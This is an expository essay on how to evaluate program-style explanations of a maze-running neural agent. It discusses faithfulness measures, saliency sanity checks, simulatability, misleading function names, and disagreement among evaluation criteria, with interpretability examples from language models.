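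Eberhardinger and colleagues cite *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023) when they ask how to assess whether an explanation is correct. This survey covers 410 articles from 2016 to 2022, and the assessment of explanations is one of its four main topics. It introduces evaluation measures and software, and recommends adapting explanations to different types of user. Eberhardinger and colleagues could choose measures from it, but they would still have to decide which ones can distinguish their maze program from others that fit the same record of the agent's behaviour.

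### Removing the cells that the program reads

Two common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, test whether an explanation has picked out the right parts of the input. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them for explanations that select words from a text. For the maze, let $s(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to its chosen action in window $x$, and let $R$ be the cells that the explanation marks. Then

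$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ is the window with only the marked cells and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the window without them. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the marked cells are enough to produce the action. It has high comprehensiveness, because the action becomes much less likely when they are gone.

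A runner turns left with a probability of 90 percent when there is a wall ahead and 10 percent otherwise. Program A marks only the cell ahead. If we keep this cell and clear the others, the probability stays at 90 percent, so sufficiency is 0. If we clear the cell ahead, the probability falls to 10 percent, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. No explanation of this runner could score better on either measure. The measures closely resemble the irrelevance and relevance tests on an agent's inputs.

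They have two weaknesses when we apply them to programs. First, we can delete a word from a sentence, but a maze window has no blank cells, so we have to replace whatever we remove. Suppose the runner works like C and faces a bend with walls ahead and on the right, and we explain it with A. If we keep the cell ahead and make the others empty, the runner probably goes forward, and A gets a bad sufficiency score of 0.8. If we make the others walls, the runner still turns left, and A gets a perfect score of 0.

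The other weakness is that the scores depend only on which cells a program reads. Programs A, B and E all read the cell ahead, so they always get the same scores, even though B is wrong about the goal.

Another measure, explanation infidelity, applies to explanations that give each cell a number for its importance. Yeh and colleagues defined it as

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Delta - \sum_j \phi_j c_j\Big)^2\Big]$$

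where $\phi_j$ is the number for cell $j$, $c_j$ is how much we remove from that cell, $\Delta$ is the resulting fall in the probability of the action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the changes we try. The numbers should predict how far the probability falls after each change, and a lower score is better. For a runner that works like C and faces a bend, removing either wall lowers the probability of a left turn by 0.8, and removing both also lowers it by 0.8. If we give each wall 0.8, the numbers predict a fall of 1.6 when both disappear. No pair of numbers fits all three cases, while program C correctly predicts that the runner will go forward in each. A program can express that two cells matter only together, which is a real advantage over a heat map.

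### Randomising the network

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation method by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and producing the explanation again. This destroys what the network learned, so an explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on it. Some popular kinds of heat map failed the test. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced much the same map after the change because it mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods, including simple gradients, passed.

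Programs fitted to behaviour would usually pass this test, because a runner with random weights moves differently and so the search has a different record to fit. Passing shows only that the program depends on the runner's actions. The test could still be useful when a language model writes the programs. If the language model proposed a wall-following program for both the trained runner and the randomised one, the proposal would reflect the language model's priors more than the record.

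We can make the test harder by changing how the network works while keeping its actions the same. If we replaced a runner that works like A with one that works like E, the maze method would have no basis for changing its program, because it uses only the actions. Researchers who extract rules from neural networks call such methods pedagogical, and call methods that work from individual neurons decompositional. By the model assumption, a faithful method should return the same program for both runners. But that program gives the engineer no information about which tests the runner uses, which is what she needs to know.

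### Predicting the agent from its program

Simulatability is often defined as how well someone can predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people see an input and the explanation and predict what the model will do. When the explanation is a program, a computer can make the prediction by running it, and the program's fidelity is how well its predictions match what the model does.

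When people make the predictions, the score also depends on how well they follow the program. Suppose program B has a fidelity of 99.8 percent and people carry it out correctly 98 percent of the time. Another program matches the runner exactly, but it is so complicated that people carry it out correctly only 80 percent of the time. People would predict the runner better with B.

People also use what they already know. If they were shown B and a window with the goal directly ahead, many would ignore the program and predict that the runner will go forward, because they assume it is trying to reach the goal. The test would credit the program for their correct prediction, even though the program is wrong. To find out what the program contributed, researchers need a comparison group that does the same prediction task without seeing it.

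Kohler and colleagues measure something narrower, the effort it takes to follow a policy. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for how hard it is to work out an action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. The two measures can differ, because a large decision tree may need only a few tests to choose any one action.

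The study applied these measures to roughly 40,000 policies. To make comparisons fair, it rewrote the policies as plain Python programs in which every operation runs in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type nearly always got similar scores, even when they differed greatly in size. The results with the rewritten programs broadly agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations.

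This supports using the scores to compare how easy policies are to follow, but the scores give no information about whether a policy correctly describes the network. D is shorter and faster than A, so it would score better on both measures whatever the runner did. A would score better than E on size even if the runner worked like E. Such scores are a sensible way to choose between programs with equal evidence behind them, but they can't make up for missing evidence.

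### What people can judge

People can say whether they find an explanation clear, and experiments can measure whether it helps them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this helpfulness utility and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. People's opinions are a poor guide even to utility. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of its behaviour. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much an explanation improved their accuracy.

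A model that is easy to follow can also make people less alert to its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Someone reading a maze program might similarly follow every line and miss that it does something absurd in front of the goal.

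Several studies have found that explanations increase trust whether or not the trust is justified. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues showing that even experts tend to trust explanations too much. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

The experiment closest to program-based explanations is by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020). They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and explained it with if-then rules that left both out. The rules matched the model's decisions closely because other features, such as where a person lived, were correlated with the missing ones. Domain experts shown these rules were much more willing to trust the model. The rules fitted the decisions in the same way that program C fits in the corridor,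 and this high fidelity made a false account of the model look well supported.

In *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), Palikhe, Wang and colleagues describe the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness as a known problem for many kinds of model, and argue that the size and complexity of language models make it worse. Written explanations sound natural, so readers may have little reason to doubt them.

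### Names that suggest reasons

Readable code has a similar problem, because a program contains names as well as instructions. In the genetic programming version of the maze method, the software gives the name "fn_3" to a learned function that tests whether the cell ahead is a wall. Here is program A with three different names for this function:

```
(if (fn_3 map) left-action forward-action)
(if (wall-ahead? map) left-action forward-action)
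(if (about-to-crash? map) left-action forward-action)
```

A computer runs the same test in each case, so the three versions have the same fidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and they agree with the network's internal steps equally well. But a reader of the last version will probably conclude that the runner turns to avoid a collision. This conclusion comes entirely from the name, and no experiment supports it.

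In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for this habit and called such names wishful mnemonics. If a programmer calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that.

Variable names can mislead even experienced programmers. Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson (2017) asked nine developers to work out what six pieces of real code did, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six, the original names gave no significant advantage, because they were poor or even misleading. The study was small. Its participants only had to understand the code, whereas someone reading a program as an explanation also has to judge whether the names apply to a separate neural network.

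People choose some of the names in the maze programs before the search begins. The agent observes a grid of numbers, in which Eberhardinger and colleagues represent an empty cell by 1 and a wall by 2. The programs call the second kind of object "wall-obj". This name describes the maze accurately, but the network might treat a 2 only as something that usually comes before a left turn. Programs written by language models are more likely to mislead readers in this way than programs with names like "fn_3", because a language model chooses familiar words for every function and variable.

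One precaution is to replace the names in a program with neutral ones before judging it, and to restore a name only after testing what it implies. The name "about-to-crash?" implies that the runner will also turn away from obstacles other than walls. We could test this by putting the runner in front of a closed door in the maze. If it tries to walk through the door, "wall-ahead?" is the better name.

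### Measures that rank explanations differently

Even if a researcher avoids these problems and measures only faithfulness, the result can depend on the measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

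Suppose a runner in the maze has a rule to turn left if the cells ahead and on the right are both walls, or if two distant cells, P and Q, are both walls. In its current window, all four cells are walls. As before, the runner turns left with 90 percent probability when the rule applies and 10 percent otherwise, and we replace removed cells with empty ones.

| Marked cells | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
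|---|---|---|
| Ahead and right | 0 | 0 |
| Ahead and P | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, because the cells ahead and on the right are enough to make the runner turn. The second scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing one wall from each pair stops the turn. Both scores are correct, since they measure different things about the same runner.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices in designing a measure: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. The same choices affect evaluations of programs. Suppose a runner follows A on runs of 500 steps, and each run ends with a step into the goal directly ahead. In half of the runs it never meets a wall ahead with the right side open, and in the other half it does so 20 times. Here is how well B and C explain this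 runner.

| Measure | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement over all steps | 99.8% | 98% |
| Share of runs reproduced without a mistake | 0% | 50% |
| Average agreement over all possible windows | 67% | 78% |

Program B does better on the first measure, and program C does better on the other two. The first two measures use the same steps but combine them differently, while the last uses different inputs. A researcher could make either program look like the better explanation by reporting only one measure.

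Shanklin and colleagues argue that these are not errors in measuring a single fixed quantity. Requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately does not settle the choices, so researchers have to justify them by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit, stating the main reasons. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and find that the notice's purpose justifies some of the procedure's choices but not others.

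A designer who wants to know whether a maze runner will finish ordinary mazes has good reason to use the middle row. Someone who plans to rearrange the maze needs something closer to the bottom row, but with windows that could occur after the change. Being open about the choice helps, but some choices are still worse than others. For example, a measure that leaves out the goal is a bad way to predict whether the runner reaches it.

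Their framework covers only measures that change the input and compare the model's scores, so we can't use any of them to determine whether a runner works like A or E.

### Could the check have failed?

A check provides evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation could have failed it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply this idea to a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. One copy of a language model turns an internal state of the original model into a few English phrases, and another copy reconstructs the state from those phrases. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original state. In the reported tests, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation between states.

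Šekrst and Geld object to treating a successful reconstruction as a check on what the description claims. They argue that it shows only that the English description contains enough information to identify the state. The description could still be wrong about what the state does, just as a serial number can identify a machine without describing it. The method's developers did support their case studies with other evidence. In one, they edited a description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

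Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers replaced this feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misunderstood the feature, the model would probably have given some other answer. Šekrst and Geld note that this check is not completely independent, because the researchers found the features in a substitute model trained to imitate the original. But the answer came from the original model, so it could have shown that the researchers were wrong.

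The maze method is closer to the reconstruction test. It searches for a program that reproduces the recorded actions from the observed states. Only programs that do this count towards the accuracy score, so a low score can be a sign that the search finds too few programs, but a high score doesn't rule out that some of them are wrong.

We can express the value of a check by comparing how likely program A is to pass it if the runner works like A and if the runner works like C:

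$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{pass})}{p(C \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{p(A)}{p(C)} \times \frac{p(\text{pass} \mid A)}{p(\text{pass} \mid C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the runner works like A rather than C after program A has passed, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. If the search selected program A because it matched the record, A was certain to match it under either hypothesis, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

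Another run through the left-bending corridor would also leave the odds unchanged, even though the data would be new to the search. If we open the right side at a bend, a runner that works like A and makes the usual mistakes turns left 90 percent of the time, and one that works like C does so 5 percent of the time. A left turn then multiplies the odds of A over C by 18.

A good measure also becomes much less useful as a check once the search optimizes for it. Nauta and colleagues suggest including measures of explanation quality in a model's training to improve accuracy and interpretability together. This may well produce better explanations. But if a search for maze programs rewarded high comprehensiveness, a high final score would mainly show that the search had succeeded in raising the score. The same thing happens more slowly when researchers revise the programming language after each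 failed test until a program passes. They can avoid this by setting aside some altered mazes before the search begins and using them only once, on the final program.
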